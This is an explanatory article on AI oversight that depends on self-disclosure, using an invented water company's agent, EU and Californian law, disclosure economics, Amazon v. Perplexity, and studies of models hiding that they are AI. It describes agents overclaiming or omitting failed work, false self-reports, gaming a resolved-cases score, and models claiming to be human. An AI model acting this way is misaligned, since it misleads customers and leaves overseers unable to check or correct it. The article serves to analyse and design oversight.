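# Oversight that depends on AI systems disclosing their own involvement

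## What these oversight schemes are and where disclosure enters

In the oversight of artificial intelligence, a self-disclosure is a statement or mark by which an AI system, or the software that runs it, reveals the system's part in something. Examples include a chatbot's notice that it is automated, a hidden mark in a generated photograph, and a coding assistant's list of the files it changed. Regulators rely on such disclosures to let people know when they are dealing with a machine. Companies use them to find out what their software did overnight, and developers give some weight to a model's reports about its own conduct when deciding whether to release it.

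In all these cases, the overseer gets some of its information about the system from the system itself. Whether this is tolerable or reckless depends mostly on which component wrote the disclosure and whether anyone can check it against another source. An invented company illustrates this.

### Hollin Water and its agent

Hollin Water supplies 200,000 households in an EU country. It pays a developer for access to a language model and has built a customer-service agent on top of it. In a typical week, the agent holds 10,000 conversations, makes 2,000 changes to customers' records and writes five public notices about burst mains or water quality, some with a generated picture. Hollin's staff test each new version for two weeks before it goes live.

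A language model is a program that takes in text and computes what text is likely to follow, a fragment at a time. Its developer first trains it on a very large body of writing, then fine-tunes it. Fine-tuning is further training on a much smaller set of chosen examples or graded answers, so that the model behaves like an assistant and declines certain requests. Hollin, which did none of this training, steers the model with a system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model before the customer's words. The company that deploys a model and writes its system prompt is called the operator. Fine-tuning changes the model wherever it runs, while a system prompt applies to one deployment. The operator can rewrite the prompt in a minute, for instance to give the agent a human name and tell it to stay in character.

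On its own, the model can only write text. It becomes an agent when software around it, called a harness, turns some of that text into actions and feeds the results back. Suppose a customer asks to move her payment date to the 15th. The model writes a tool call, a short structured request that names a function (change payment date) and its inputs (account 4471, day 15). The harness runs that request against the customer database and adds the database's reply to the text the model reads next. The model then writes another tool call or a message to the customer. As requests and replies pass through, the harness can copy each one into a file called the action log.

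Now suppose the database replies that the record is locked and nothing has changed, but the model tells the customer that her payment date is now the 15th. Hollin then has two conflicting records of the same event. The model wrote its message as a likely continuation of the conversation, and nothing in that process forces the message to match the database. The log entry came from code that copies whatever passes through, so it would contain the database's error reply whatever the model wrote afterwards. The model can produce a false message just by choosing different words, but the agent could falsify the log only if it had access to the place where the harness stores it. Hollin's engineers can check the permissions to see whether it does.

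The log is reliable but narrow, because it contains calls and results, not the reasons for them. If the agent cancels a payment plan without being asked, the log will show the cancellation and its time, but Hollin will still have to ask the model why it happened, or guess. A harness also records only what people built it to record. And 2,000 changes a week make a long file, which is why people ask agents for a summary.

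### Identity, authorship, actions, and misconduct or aims

Hollin's agent can disclose to customers that it is an AI. Hollin can put a fixed banner above the chat window, the harness can add a line to the start of every conversation, or the model can answer truthfully when a customer asks whether she is talking to a person. Without the disclosure, the customer can't decide how far to trust the advice, how much to reveal, or when to insist on a human. Hollin's regulator also won't get complaints about the AI from people who don't know they dealt with one. The banner appears every time the page loads, while the model's answer depends on its training and the system prompt, and measured rates of honest answers vary a great deal.

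Authorship of content is a separate matter because a notice circulates without the conversation that produced it. When the agent writes a warning to boil tap water and adds a picture, the developer's software may place a machine-readable mark in the file for platforms' software to read, and Hollin may print a visible label for residents and journalists. A social media platform that carries the notice may show the label or lose it. If both the mark and the label are missing, no one who receives the notice can reliably tell a generated picture of a flooded pumping station from a photograph of one. A false mark on a real photograph gives people a reason to dismiss it. Partial marking can also mislead people, because once most generated pictures carry a mark, they start to treat unmarked pictures as genuine.

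The agent's actions are recorded in a final report, which the model writes to tell the user what it did, and in an action log, which the harness writes. Customers see only the report. Hollin's staff could see both, though in a busy week they will mostly read reports. Suppose 40 of the week's 2,000 changes failed or hit the wrong account, but the reports describe all 2,000 as complete. Staff who rely on the reports cannot identify the 40 errors, so they cannot reverse them. A report that asserts work the log shows was not done is an overclaim. Reports can also mislead by omission, leaving out something the reader needed to know without stating anything false. Omissions are harder to catch because no sentence in the report contradicts the log.

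The last kind concerns the model's own misconduct or aims. During the two weeks of testing, Hollin's staff might ask the model whether it broke an instruction, or whether it would behave differently if it believed nobody was watching. Only the model can write the answer, which is called a self-report. A harness can record that the agent closed 300 complaints without replying, but not that it did so to raise its score for resolved cases, if that was the reason. The test team, the developer and perhaps an outside auditor read the self-report. Without one, they must judge the agent on the behaviour they happened to observe. A false self-report can be worse than none, because a reassuring answer gives them a reason to stop looking. Models can also admit to things they never did.

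Hollin can therefore leave much of the disclosure of identity, authorship and actions to software that works the same way regardless of what the model writes, but it can't do this for the disclosure of aims.

### Legal duties in December 2026

The statutes bind companies, because a model cannot owe a duty or pay a fine. The most developed rules are in Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which divides the duties between providers and deployers. Under the definitions in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a provider is anyone who develops an AI system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer is anyone who uses a system under its own authority, other than for personal, non-professional purposes. (The Act's term "operator" covers providers, deployers, importers and distributors.) Hollin built its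 agent on a bought model and runs it under the Hollin name, so on a plain reading it is both provider and deployer, and cannot assume that the model's developer carries the provider's duties.

| Duty | Who owes it | Start date |
|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 50(1): let people know they are interacting with an AI | Provider | 2 August 2026 |
| EU, Article 50(2): machine-readable marking of generated audio, images, video and text | Provider | 2 August 2026; 2 December 2026 for systems on the market before 2 August |
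| EU, Article 50(3): tell people about emotion recognition or biometric categorisation | Deployer | 2 August 2026 |
| EU, Article 50(4): label deepfakes and some public-interest text | Deployer | 2 August 2026 |
| California: hidden marking of images, video and audio, and a free tool to check for it | Maker of a publicly accessible generative system | 2 August 2026 above one million monthly users; 30 September 2026 for the rest |

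The December date causes confusion because it does not apply to every system. Article 111(4), the controlling text, gives the extra four months only to providers of generative systems already on the market before 2 August 2026. Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reproduces the article. A system launched on 3 August had to mark its output from its first day. The law firm Reed Smith opens its account of the rules by giving 2 December as the date for Article 50(2) without qualification, though its timeline further down is more exact. The grace period has ended, so the distinction matters only for output from August to early December.

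Under Article 50(1), as set out in the European Commission's *Article 50*, the provider must design the system so that people learn they are dealing with an AI, at the latest at the first interaction, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. The wording does not require the model itself to tell them. Hollin's banner is enough if it is clear and accessible, and it is the safer choice. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, a set of official answers to common questions, adds that providers should read the exception for obvious cases narrowly.

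The Commission's guidelines of 20 July 2026 cover agents in more detail. The law firm Reed Smith reports that an agent must disclose that it is artificial and on whose behalf it acts, at key steps such as authorisation, reporting and validation. If Hollin's agent writes to a plumbing contractor to book a repair, the contractor should learn that an AI is writing and that it writes for Hollin. The guidelines are a non-binding interpretation, as the law firm Orrick notes in *EU AI Act* (2026), but they are the best available indication of how the Commission reads the Act.

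The marking duty in Article 50(2) is awkward for a company in Hollin's position because it falls on the system's provider, while the model's developer often has the practical means of marking generated text or pictures. Hollin would be wise to agree with the developer by contract on what marks the model's output carries. The duty has exceptions for standard editing and, according to the European Commission's answers, for source code and for output that passes only between machines and is never seen by people. Most of the agent's tool calls fall under that last exception, so the duty applies mainly to what the agent publishes and to few of its other actions.

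Hollin is a deployer, so Article 50(4) applies to its notices. The Act defines a deepfake as generated or altered image, audio or video that resembles existing people, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely appear authentic. A realistic picture of a repair crew at Hollin's actual pumping station, when no crew was there, probably qualifies and needs a label that people can perceive without special tools. The hidden mark in the file does not meet this requirement. The rule for text is more lenient. A notice on water quality counts as a matter of public interest because it concerns public health, but Hollin may leave it unlabelled if a person has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. The review must cover the substance of the notice, and the European Commission does not accept a spell-check as sufficient. According to Reed Smith's summary of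 the guidelines, a platform that only carries the notice is not a deployer and does not have to label it under this article.

*Chapter XII*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, caps fines for breaching Article 50 of the Act at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small, medium-sized and small mid-cap companies, the cap is whichever is lower. If Hollin turns over €100 million and counts as a small mid-cap, it can be fined at most €3 million. A firm too big for that category can be fined up to €15 million, or up to 3% of its turnover if that turnover exceeds €500 million. National market surveillance authorities do most of the enforcement. The Commission's AI Office handles cases where one company provides both the model and the system, or where the system is part of a very large platform or search engine.

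Companies can sign a voluntary Code of Practice to help show that they comply with the marking and labelling duties, although signing does not prove that they do. The Code, published on 10 June 2026, sets out technical measures for making marks last. Authorities may count signing in a company's favour when they set a fine, and companies that don't sign can expect more requests for information.

Article 50 does not cover a model's misconduct or aims. The Act also does not apply to research, testing and development before a system reaches the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. Hollin's staff could therefore receive false self-reports throughout two weeks of laboratory tests and have no claim under the Act. At that stage, honest self-reports depend on the developer's training of the model and the staff's own checks.

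California's AI Transparency Act took effect on 2 August 2026, and the legislature rewrote it through SB 1000, effective 30 September. The Act now covers anyone who produces a generative AI system that the public can access in the state (CalMatters, 2026), whereas the earlier version applied only to systems with more than one million monthly users. As far as is technically feasible, producers must embed a hidden disclosure in every image, video or audio file, giving their name, the system and version, the time, a unique identifier, and whether the system created or altered the content. They must also offer a free tool that reads the disclosure. These duties don't extend to text, so a written notice like Hollin's would need no mark. The rewrite also dropped the requirement to offer users a visible label (Morrison Foerster, *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements*, 2026), which leaves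 Californians more dependent on the checking tool than Europeans are.

The August version set a penalty of $5,000 per violation, with each day counting as a new violation, according to TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative*. The legislature's digest of SB 1000 lists no change to the penalty. At that rate, a company that goes 30 days without a checking tool owes $150,000, a small sum for a large developer but a serious one for a new company. The state attorney general, city attorneys and county counsel can sue. Individuals can't sue under this act, but a separate California law on companion chatbots lets injured users claim the greater of their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, according to the law firm O'Melveny.

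Other jurisdictions also place the duties on companies, but with different triggers. Since September 2025, China has required services that generate content to attach both visible and hidden labels, and has made platforms partly responsible for checking for them. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires AI businesses to tell users in advance that a service runs on generative AI and to label its output. Utah requires a business that uses generative AI in consumer dealings to disclose it when a customer clearly asks. In a chat window, the company's compliance can therefore depend on the model's answer.

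Early evidence suggests that companies were slow to meet these duties. In August 2026 Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, and the human rights group WITNESS looked for public detection tools at thirteen companies large enough to fall under the original Californian threshold. Seven appeared to have none, and only one of the others had a tool that recognised every test image from its own generator. The census dates from the first weeks of the new rules, before the EU's December deadline for older systems, so it is better evidence of how prepared companies were than of how they will behave once the rules are established.

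## Deciding how much an oversight scheme can rest on disclosure

A legal duty to disclose does not guarantee disclosure, as the missing detection tools of August 2026 suggest. The discloser may be a company, a model or the software around a model. Before relying on it, a designer should ask whether it has the relevant fact, can express that fact in a form the recipient will understand, loses little by disclosing it, and runs a serious risk of being caught if it doesn't. An oversight scheme can rely heavily on disclosure when all four conditions are met.

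### What goes wrong without each condition

Hollin cannot label a picture as AI-made if the freelance designer who supplied it never mentioned using a generator. Penalties don't help, because a company that expects fines for omitting facts it never had will probably label everything, and residents then can't use the label to tell generated pictures from photographs. A model usually has a fact only when it appears in the text the model is processing. If the database accepts a change at noon and a nightly job reverses it, the agent's report, though accurate when written, is wrong by morning.

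Someone who knows that an AI was involved still needs a place to say so. If a contractor's booking form has no field for "an AI filled this in", even a willing operator can't disclose it there. The recipient's attention is also limited. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, modelled a salesman who holds N facts about a product and a buyer who can absorb only k of them. In equilibrium the salesman reports the k most favourable facts, all of them true. If Hollin's managers read ten lines a week about 2,000 record changes, and whoever writes those lines gains from a good impression, the managers should expect the ten most favourable lines. Hollin can guard against this by fixing in advance what the report must contain, starting with the number of failed changes.

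Companies have much more to lose from some disclosures than from others. Hollin's chat banner may lose it a few customers who would rather phone, while admitting that the agent altered 40 accounts by mistake means paying compensation and perhaps facing action by the regulator. A model's training may have rewarded confident claims more than admissions, which can also make the model less likely to admit what it did.

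If nobody can detect when operators fail to disclose, the scheme gradually favours dishonest operators, because only honest ones bear the burden of disclosing. An inspector can check a disclosure banner by opening the page, but has no equally easy way to check a model's statement that it would behave the same if unobserved.

With enough auditing, an operator will make even an expensive disclosure because hiding the information is likely to be detected. But auditing cannot help if the information is unavailable or there is no channel for disclosing it.

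### When silence counts as bad news

Some schemes need less enforcement than one might expect, because people draw conclusions from silence. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) explains this with a box of apples. Buyers know that the box holds at most 100 apples and that the seller knows the number. The seller may be vague or say nothing, but he may not lie. If he says "at least six", buyers conclude that there are exactly six, because with seven he would have said "at least seven" and got a better price. If he says nothing, they conclude that the box is empty. He therefore does best to state the true number.

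The argument also works with several companies. Suppose a regulator invites five water companies to publish the share of their agents' final reports that overclaim, and the true rates are 1%, 2%, 3%, 4% and 5%. If all five stay silent, the regulator assumes each has the average rate, 3%. The companies at 1% and 2% therefore gain by publishing, which raises the average among the silent companies to 4%. The company at 3% then publishes too, which raises the average to 4.5%, so the company at 4% also publishes. Only the company at 5% stays silent, and the regulator can infer its rate. Grossman thought this result reasonably obvious where sellers compete, but found it remarkable that a monopolist with rational customers comes under the same pressure.

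In Milgrom's model, a salesman facing a buyer with unlimited attention discloses everything, because the buyer assumes that anything withheld is very unfavourable. Milgrom acknowledged that the buyer must be able to verify each claim, including the statement "I have reported everything I know". Grossman's version requires that checking and communicating cost almost nothing, that sellers cannot lie, and that buyers know the seller has the information.

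The last of these often fails in AI oversight. If the example also includes five companies that have never measured their overclaims, with true rates that also average 3%, the regulator can't tell them from companies that have measured and are withholding the result. The companies at 1%, 2% and 3% still publish. But the silent group, made up of the five unmeasured companies and those at 4% and 5%, averages about 3.4%, so the two worst companies look better if they don't publish, and they stay silent. A rule that everyone must measure would restore the pressure to publish, because a company could no longer be silent simply because it hadn't measured.

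Identity is a harder case because a website's operator doesn't know which visitors are agents, whereas someone buying apples knows they are dealing with a seller. If two visitors in every 100 are agents and neither identifies itself, a site that treats silence as a sign of automation turns away 98 people to stop two agents. The same problem applies to pictures as long as most unmarked ones are ordinary photographs. An overseer can therefore infer little from silence about identity or authorship, so the scheme needs an independent way to detect AI involvement.

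Grossman also considered qualities that nobody can verify directly. A buyer can't easily judge how well a car is built but can tell whether it breaks down, so the seller can offer a warranty instead of a description. Similarly, Hollin could ask the model's developer to pay a fixed sum for every failed change that the agent reports as complete. Buyers in Grossman's model would take a refusal as a sign of poor quality. Hollin should be more careful about drawing that conclusion, because Grossman assumes that the chance of a breakdown depends only on the quality of the seller's product, while the agent's failures also depend on Hollin's own system prompt.

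### When nobody can check the claim

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, studied a well-informed speaker whose interests differ from the listener's and whose statements the listener cannot verify. They showed that such a speaker in effect reports only which of several ranges the truth lies in, and that the report is more informative when their interests are closer.

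A simple version of their model illustrates how much detail is lost. Suppose a vendor knows how reliable its agent is on a scale from 0 to 100, and Hollin, which considers every score equally likely, wants to let the agent make that percentage of changes without human review. The vendor wants the percentage to be 10 points higher than the agent's true score, and each side's dissatisfaction grows with the square of the distance from its preferred figure. The vendor can't credibly report an exact score such as 62, because Hollin would suspect the score was inflated and subtract 10, and the vendor would foresee this and add 10 more.

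The most Hollin can reliably learn from the vendor is whether the score is above or below 30. Hollin allows 15% if the vendor says "below" and 65% if it says "above", the midpoints of the two ranges. A vendor whose agent scores exactly 30 would like 40%, which is equally far from both, so it has no preference between the two messages. Vendors with lower scores prefer to say "below" and those with higher scores prefer to say "above", so both groups report truthfully. If the vendor wants only 2 points more than the score warrants, Hollin can learn which of up to five ranges the score falls in. If it wants 25 points more, Hollin can learn nothing from what it says.

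A model's answers about its own aims are close to this situation, since Hollin has no record to compare them with. If training made reassuring answers more likely whether or not they are true, they are very weak evidence of the model's aims. The theory fits imperfectly because it describes a speaker who pursues an interest, while a model has an interest only in the sense that training favoured some outputs over others. Training may also have favoured accurate answers.

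*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* sorts most theory of direct communication into these two approaches. In one, speakers can withhold information but not lie, and the other follows the tradition of Sobel and Crawford. A designer can often choose which applies by rewording the question. For example, nobody can check the answer to "Did you handle the accounts carefully?", but staff can compare the answer to "List the accounts you changed" with the action log.

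### How much auditing a duty to disclose needs

Many disclosure duties fall between these extremes, because someone can check the claim but checking every case would cost too much. In *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, Kaplow and Shavell (1994) showed that a rule-breaker will come forward when the penalty for reporting is no more than the probability of an examination multiplied by the fine. The same comparison applies to an operator deciding whether to disclose lawful but unpopular use of AI.

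Suppose disclosure costs an operator €10,000 and the fine for hiding is €200,000. An audit catches hiding 80% of the time. If auditors examine a share *a* of cases, an operator that hides faces an expected fine of *a* × 0.8 × €200,000, or *a* × €160,000. This reaches €10,000 when *a* is 6.25%. If auditors look at only 2% of cases, the expected fine is €3,200 and hiding leaves the operator €6,800 better off on average. (How many cases an auditor must sample to estimate the non-disclosure rate is a separate question.)

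The calculation assumes an operator that cares only about its average outcome and knows the audit rate. A cautious company will disclose even at a lower audit rate, while one that believes it won't be caught may need a higher audit rate before it discloses.

Everything changes when disclosure itself brings a penalty, such as lost customers or a blocked service. The fine and the quality of the audits stay the same in these cases:

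| What disclosure costs the operator | Total cost | Minimum audit rate |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling and paperwork | €10,000 | 6.25% |
| The same, plus €30,000 in lost sales | €40,000 | 25% |
| The same, plus €90,000 in lost sales | €100,000 | 62.5% |
| The same, plus exclusion from a market worth €190,000 | €200,000 | No rate is enough |

For exclusion, the formula gives a required audit rate of 125%, so an operator would rather hide even if auditors examined everyone. Doubling the fine to €400,000 halves every required rate, including this one, to 62.5%. Better audits help less because detection can only rise from 80% to 100%, which lowers the required rate for a €10,000 disclosure cost from 6.25% to 5%. When disclosure costs are high, a designer will usually achieve more by reducing them than by hiring auditors.

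This is partly why enforcers go easier on people who report themselves. In Kaplow and Shavell's model, the authority sets the penalty for violators who report themselves at or just below the expected fine for those who don't. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 companies have broken a rule. The authority audits 5% of the companies, its audits are accurate, and the fine is €200,000, so a violator's expected fine is €10,000. If the authority accepts €10,000 from anyone who comes forward, the offence still costs €10,000 on average, so deterrence is unchanged. But the 100 violators now report, and the authority only needs to audit 5% of the other 900, which means 45 audits instead of 50. Violators who dislike risk also gain, because they pay a known sum instead of risking a €200,000 fine.

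The penalty for reporting an offence can't be too lenient, though. In the model, people commit the offence whenever their gain is at least as large as the reporting penalty or the expected fine, whichever is smaller. A full pardon would lead every violator to report, but it would also remove the reason to obey. Anyone designing rewards for an AI system that admits its faults has to avoid the same mistake.

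### Amazon v. Perplexity

A dispute between Amazon and Perplexity, an AI start-up, illustrates the penalty for disclosure. In 2025, Perplexity released a web browser called Comet, with an optional agent, the Assistant, that can shop on a website for the user. Browsers identify themselves to websites with a short line of text called a user-agent string. Perplexity decided not to use a string that would reveal when the Assistant was active. In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, Judge Smith (2026) put that decision at the core of the dispute and noted that such a string would have let Amazon block the Assistant.

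Perplexity therefore knew that its agent was involved and could easily have said so. But if it did, its users might lose access to Amazon's store through the agent.

In *Demand to Cease and Desist*, Amazon's lawyer Kaba (2025) argued that a store must be able to recognise agents to monitor them and restrict those that put customers at risk. He cited security reports that attackers could hijack Comet to steal data, and complained that the agent might miss the best price or delivery option. According to Kaba, Amazon blocked Comet in August 2025 and Perplexity released a version that got round the block within 24 hours. Smith recorded that the parties dispute whether Perplexity knowingly altered the string.

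Perplexity presented the dispute as a matter of user choice. It accused Amazon of using "litigious bullying" to stop people from shopping with their own assistants (Digital Commerce 360, 2025) and, according to Reuters, of abusing its market dominance to stifle competition.

Perplexity has a respectable technical case. Educated Guesswork's *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity* points out that websites have long treated browsers differently according to their user-agent strings, and that browser makers have responded by disguising their browsers. Vivaldi mostly sends Chrome's string, and Brave does something similar much of the time. An agent can also ignore the sponsored products that vendors pay Amazon to display, which is better for the shopper than for Amazon. And if a site may demand identification in order to turn agents away, it could do the same to browsers that block advertisements. These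 arguments don't answer Amazon's security concern, which Educated Guesswork accepts as a real problem for agents that read untrusted pages. Amazon can't restrict a badly secured agent that it can't recognise, but its wish to block the Assistant gave Perplexity a strong reason to keep it unrecognisable.

On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction against Perplexity, a temporary order made before trial. She found strong evidence that Perplexity entered password-protected accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon". Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) explains that the user's consent was not enough. Chesney applied the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and its Californian equivalent. An earlier appeals ruling had let a platform withdraw a third party's access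 even when users had shared their passwords, but no court had yet applied that ruling to AI agents, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026). Chesney delayed her order for seven days, and the appeals court then suspended the order while it considered the case.

On 4 August the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, threw out the injunction. The federal law punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. Smith, writing for the court, read "whoever" to mean a person and held that the Assistant is a tool. Perplexity's servers never communicate directly with Amazon's, so on the evidence before the court it was the user who accessed the store, with the Assistant's help. Smith also worried that Amazon's reading could expose ordinary shoppers to criminal liability. He found the evidence of harm weak because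 only one of the security risks Amazon's expert described involved a shopping site, and that site wasn't Amazon's.

Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Wins Court Order Blocking Perplexity’s AI Shopping Bots* (2026) had described the suit as being about failure to disclose when Comet is shopping. The appeals court ruled on who had "accessed" the computers, not on whether an agent must identify itself. It decided only whether Amazon was likely to win, so the case continues. Smith left open tort claims and cases in which a company controls its agent more closely. He added that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service for users.

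Those terms may matter more than the hacking statutes. The law firm Ropes & Gray cites the data company hiQ, which beat LinkedIn at the appeals court in a dispute over the federal hacking law. A lower court later found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended in a consent judgment with $500,000 in damages. Amazon's terms bind its users, however, and comments published with *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) suggest that Amazon might be able to pursue the shoppers themselves. The digital-rights group EFF, which had filed a brief supporting Perplexity's reading, welcomed the ruling because, in its view, large companies too often use the hacking law against makers of new tools.

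The ruling also gives developers a reason to route an agent's traffic through the user's own browser, where it is hardest for a website to tell the agent from the customer. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* warns developers that an agent carries more legal risk if it doesn't go through the user's computer.

A site that wants agents to identify themselves honestly can lower the cost of doing so. It could promise to serve identified agents on stated terms, such as a cap on requests and human confirmation before payment, and block only those it catches hiding that they are agents. If identified agents kept three-quarters of the €190,000 market in the table, the cost of disclosing would fall from €200,000 to €57,500, and an audit rate of 36% would be enough, whereas before no rate was.

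### The cost in trust

Customers can penalise disclosure simply by buying less. Luo, Tong, Fang and colleagues (2019), in *Machines vs. Humans*, randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to sales calls from a chatbot or a human. When the chatbot did not identify itself, it sold as well as proficient staff. When it identified itself before the conversation, purchases fell by almost 80%. Later disclosure reduced the drop, but Article 50 rules it out. Customers with experience of AI also reacted less, so the drop may well be smaller now that so many people use chatbots.

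People who disclose using AI in their own work face a similar penalty. In the thirteen experiments of *The Transparency Dilemma* (2025), Schilke and Reimann found that people and organisations that disclosed their use of AI were trusted less than those that did not. The effect held whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. The experiments measured trust in whoever had used the AI, not judgements of the work itself.

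Schilke and Reimann also found that exposure by someone else did more damage than disclosure, which makes enforcement easier. Suppose disclosure costs an operator €40,000 in all, while exposure costs it €60,000 in lost business on top of the €200,000 fine. The audit threshold is then 40,000 divided by 0.8 × 260,000, or about 19%, compared with 25% when the fine is the only threat. Publishing the names of companies caught hiding their use of AI is therefore a cheap way to add to the deterrent effect of a fine.

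A designer shouldn't try to entirely eliminate the loss of trust that disclosure causes, because a customer who relies less on advice after learning that a machine wrote it may be making the adjustment that disclosure was meant to allow.

### Whether a penalty can reach a model

All these calculations assume a discloser that can lose something and will change its behaviour to avoid losing it. Companies fit this assumption reasonably well, but Hu, Rong and Van Kleek (2026) argue in *Dissociative Identity* that agents built on language models do not. Reputation and sanctions assume a lasting identity whose behaviour continues over time, that responds to punishment and that cannot easily be swapped for another. An agent, by contrast, is a combination of a model, a system prompt, tool permissions and sometimes an external memory, and changing any of them may change its behaviour.

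If Hollin's agent conceals 40 failed changes in March, Hollin may have rewritten the prompt and the developer may have replaced the model by May. A bad rating attached to the agent's name would then apply to a system that has little in common with the one that misreported. Hollin could also retire the name and start again with a clean record.

One objection is that companies change too, since staff leave, owners sell, and a disgraced firm can reopen under a new name. The law handles this by attaching liability to a registered entity with assets, and a regulator could similarly tie each agent to a registered operator that has posted a deposit. That would work by giving the operator, rather than the agent, something to lose. The argument in *Dissociative Identity* is also conceptual, and the paper does not measure how models respond when told of a penalty. Training does change a model's behaviour,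 but it does so by altering the model, not by giving a lasting party a reason to fear the next fine.

Hu and colleagues conclude that governance should rely on making agents observable and on protocols that constrain them in advance. Disclosure schemes need only a narrower conclusion, which is that penalties should fall on the operator or developer and work only to the extent that the company can see what its agent did. A fine for false final reports gives Hollin a reason to compare reports with the action log. If Hollin keeps no log, the fine punishes it for something it could not have known.

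### Choosing the role of a disclosure

The table applies the four conditions to Hollin. A designer who is unsure whether a condition holds should assume it doesn't until someone has tested it.

| Role | When it is appropriate | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Main safeguard | The discloser has the fact and can express it, and audits are frequent enough to outweigh the cost of disclosing | A banner that tells customers the chat is automated, which an inspector can check by opening the page |
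| Supplement | The discloser has the fact and can express it, but disclosing is costly or checks are too rare, and overseers have another source of evidence | An agent's final report, read alongside the action log |
| No safeguard | The discloser lacks the fact or a way to express it, or nobody can check a claim that the discloser has reason to shade | A model's assurance that it would behave the same if unobserved |

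## Getting an AI system to say that it is one

Only people who look at the chat window see Hollin's banner. A customer who phones instead learns about the AI from a spoken answer. If the agent fills in a form on a plumbing contractor's website, the contractor can learn about it from the technical details of the request. Hollin's engineers can learn that a coding agent wrote the code they are reading from a line in the code's history. The operator can suppress each of these disclosures with one instruction or setting.

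### A person in conversation

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has measured how models respond when people ask whether they are AI. In *RealityTest*, Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues (2026) asked 784 people from 49 countries to imagine a conversation in which they were unsure whether they were talking to a human, and to write or speak what they would say next to find out. This produced 3,152 questions in five languages. About 31% asked outright, 18% asked something personal, such as "Are you married?", and 11% set a test, such as a request for a video call. In 37% of cases, people did not clearly probe. People asked outright less often in dating scenarios, probably because the question would offend a human match.

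The team then gave each model a role, such as a bank's customer-service agent, in a system prompt that didn't mention disclosure, and asked it the direct questions. Only a clear statement that it was an AI counted as disclosure, so an evasive reply scored the same as a false one. Disclosure rates ranged from 8% to 92% across the 17 text models and from 10% to 57% across the 6 speech models. OpenAI's GPT-4o disclosed 13% of the time and its later GPT-5.1 86%, so the company that made a model is a poor guide to whether the model will disclose.

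The wording of the question affected disclosure more than the choice of model did. In text, wording accounted for 26% of the variance in disclosure and the model for 18%. In speech, the figures were 37% and 10%. Even Claude Haiku 4.5, which had the highest disclosure rate, disclosed less than half the time for some wordings. If Hollin's testers type "Are you an AI?" a hundred times, they will learn little about how the system responds to other wordings. Asking another model to write the test questions is of limited help, because Gausen and colleagues found machine-written questions much less varied than human ones.

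They also varied the system prompt for the three best text models and the three best speech models. These models disclosed that they were AI in 75% to 91% of cases with no role, and in 52% to 78% with a role. An instruction to stay in character lowered the rates further. The single line "Never say you are AI" reduced them to between 3% and 27%. Claude Opus 4.6 fell from nearly 90% with no role to under 5% with that line.

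Suppose 500 of Hollin's 10,000 weekly customers wonder whether they are talking to a person, and 31% of them ask outright. If the model discloses 66% of the time, as Opus 4.6 did in the role scenarios, about 102 of the 155 who ask get a clear answer. The other 398 of the 500 have to guess, unless an indirect question leads the model to reveal that it is an AI. If someone at Hollin adds the suppression line, fewer than 8 of the 155 get a clear answer.

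Assigning a model a professional role has a similar effect, even when nobody mentions concealment. Diep (2025), in *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas*, asked each of sixteen publicly downloadable models four questions about its expertise, starting with how it had acquired its knowledge. When the models had no role, or the role of an AI assistant, at least 99.8% of the answers acknowledged that the respondent was an AI. When the system prompt gave them a human profession, 36.2% did. The rate was 60.1% for a financial adviser and 24.0% for a neurosurgeon. On the first question alone, the neurosurgeon's rate was 3.8%.

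Diep's prompts assigned the models a human career, such as 25 years in surgery, so an honest answer contradicted the instructions. None of the four questions was directly about being an AI, so the results show what a patient would learn without asking that. Larger models did not disclose reliably more often than smaller ones, so Hollin can't solve the problem by buying a bigger model.

Models also claim to be human without being told to. In *Is This a Bot?*, Wynne tested eight flagship models on IsThisABotBench, a benchmark of agent tasks. All eight obeyed the operator's explicit instructions to conceal that they were AI. When the operator gave no such instruction but the task rewarded passing as human, seven claimed to be human. This count doesn't show how often each model made the claim.

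In the worst case, the operator is a criminal. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), a study of romance scams, researchers instructed three older models to keep up a human persona, then asked each one five questions, 20 times per question. In one question, they told the model that using AI to deceive people is unethical and that it should admit what it was. None of the models disclosed that it was an AI in any of the 300 answers.

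Developers have since replaced many of the models in these studies, so Hollin shouldn't use any of the rates for its own agent. It can more safely assume that its agent will be sensitive to a line of instruction, since that sensitivity appeared in all of these experiments.

### Why a role displaces the truth

Language models learn mostly from text written by people. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) explains that a model predicting how a helpful human assistant would respond will claim to be human when asked, because a human assistant would. Developers have to fine-tune the model to disclose that it is an AI, but fine-tuning also makes it follow the operator's instructions and play the roles it is given. When an instruction or role conflicts with disclosure, the model usually follows the instruction or stays in the role.

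In a second experiment, Diep tried different additions to the neurosurgeon prompt. With the original prompt, the models disclosed that they were AI in 22.7% of answers. An instruction always to prioritise honesty raised this only to 26.2%, while "If asked about your true nature, answer honestly" raised it to 66.6%. Telling the model that it was *roleplaying* a neurosurgeon lowered the rate to 12.4%. The models could disclose while keeping the role, but a general instruction to be honest had little effect compared with one that specifically covered questions about identity.

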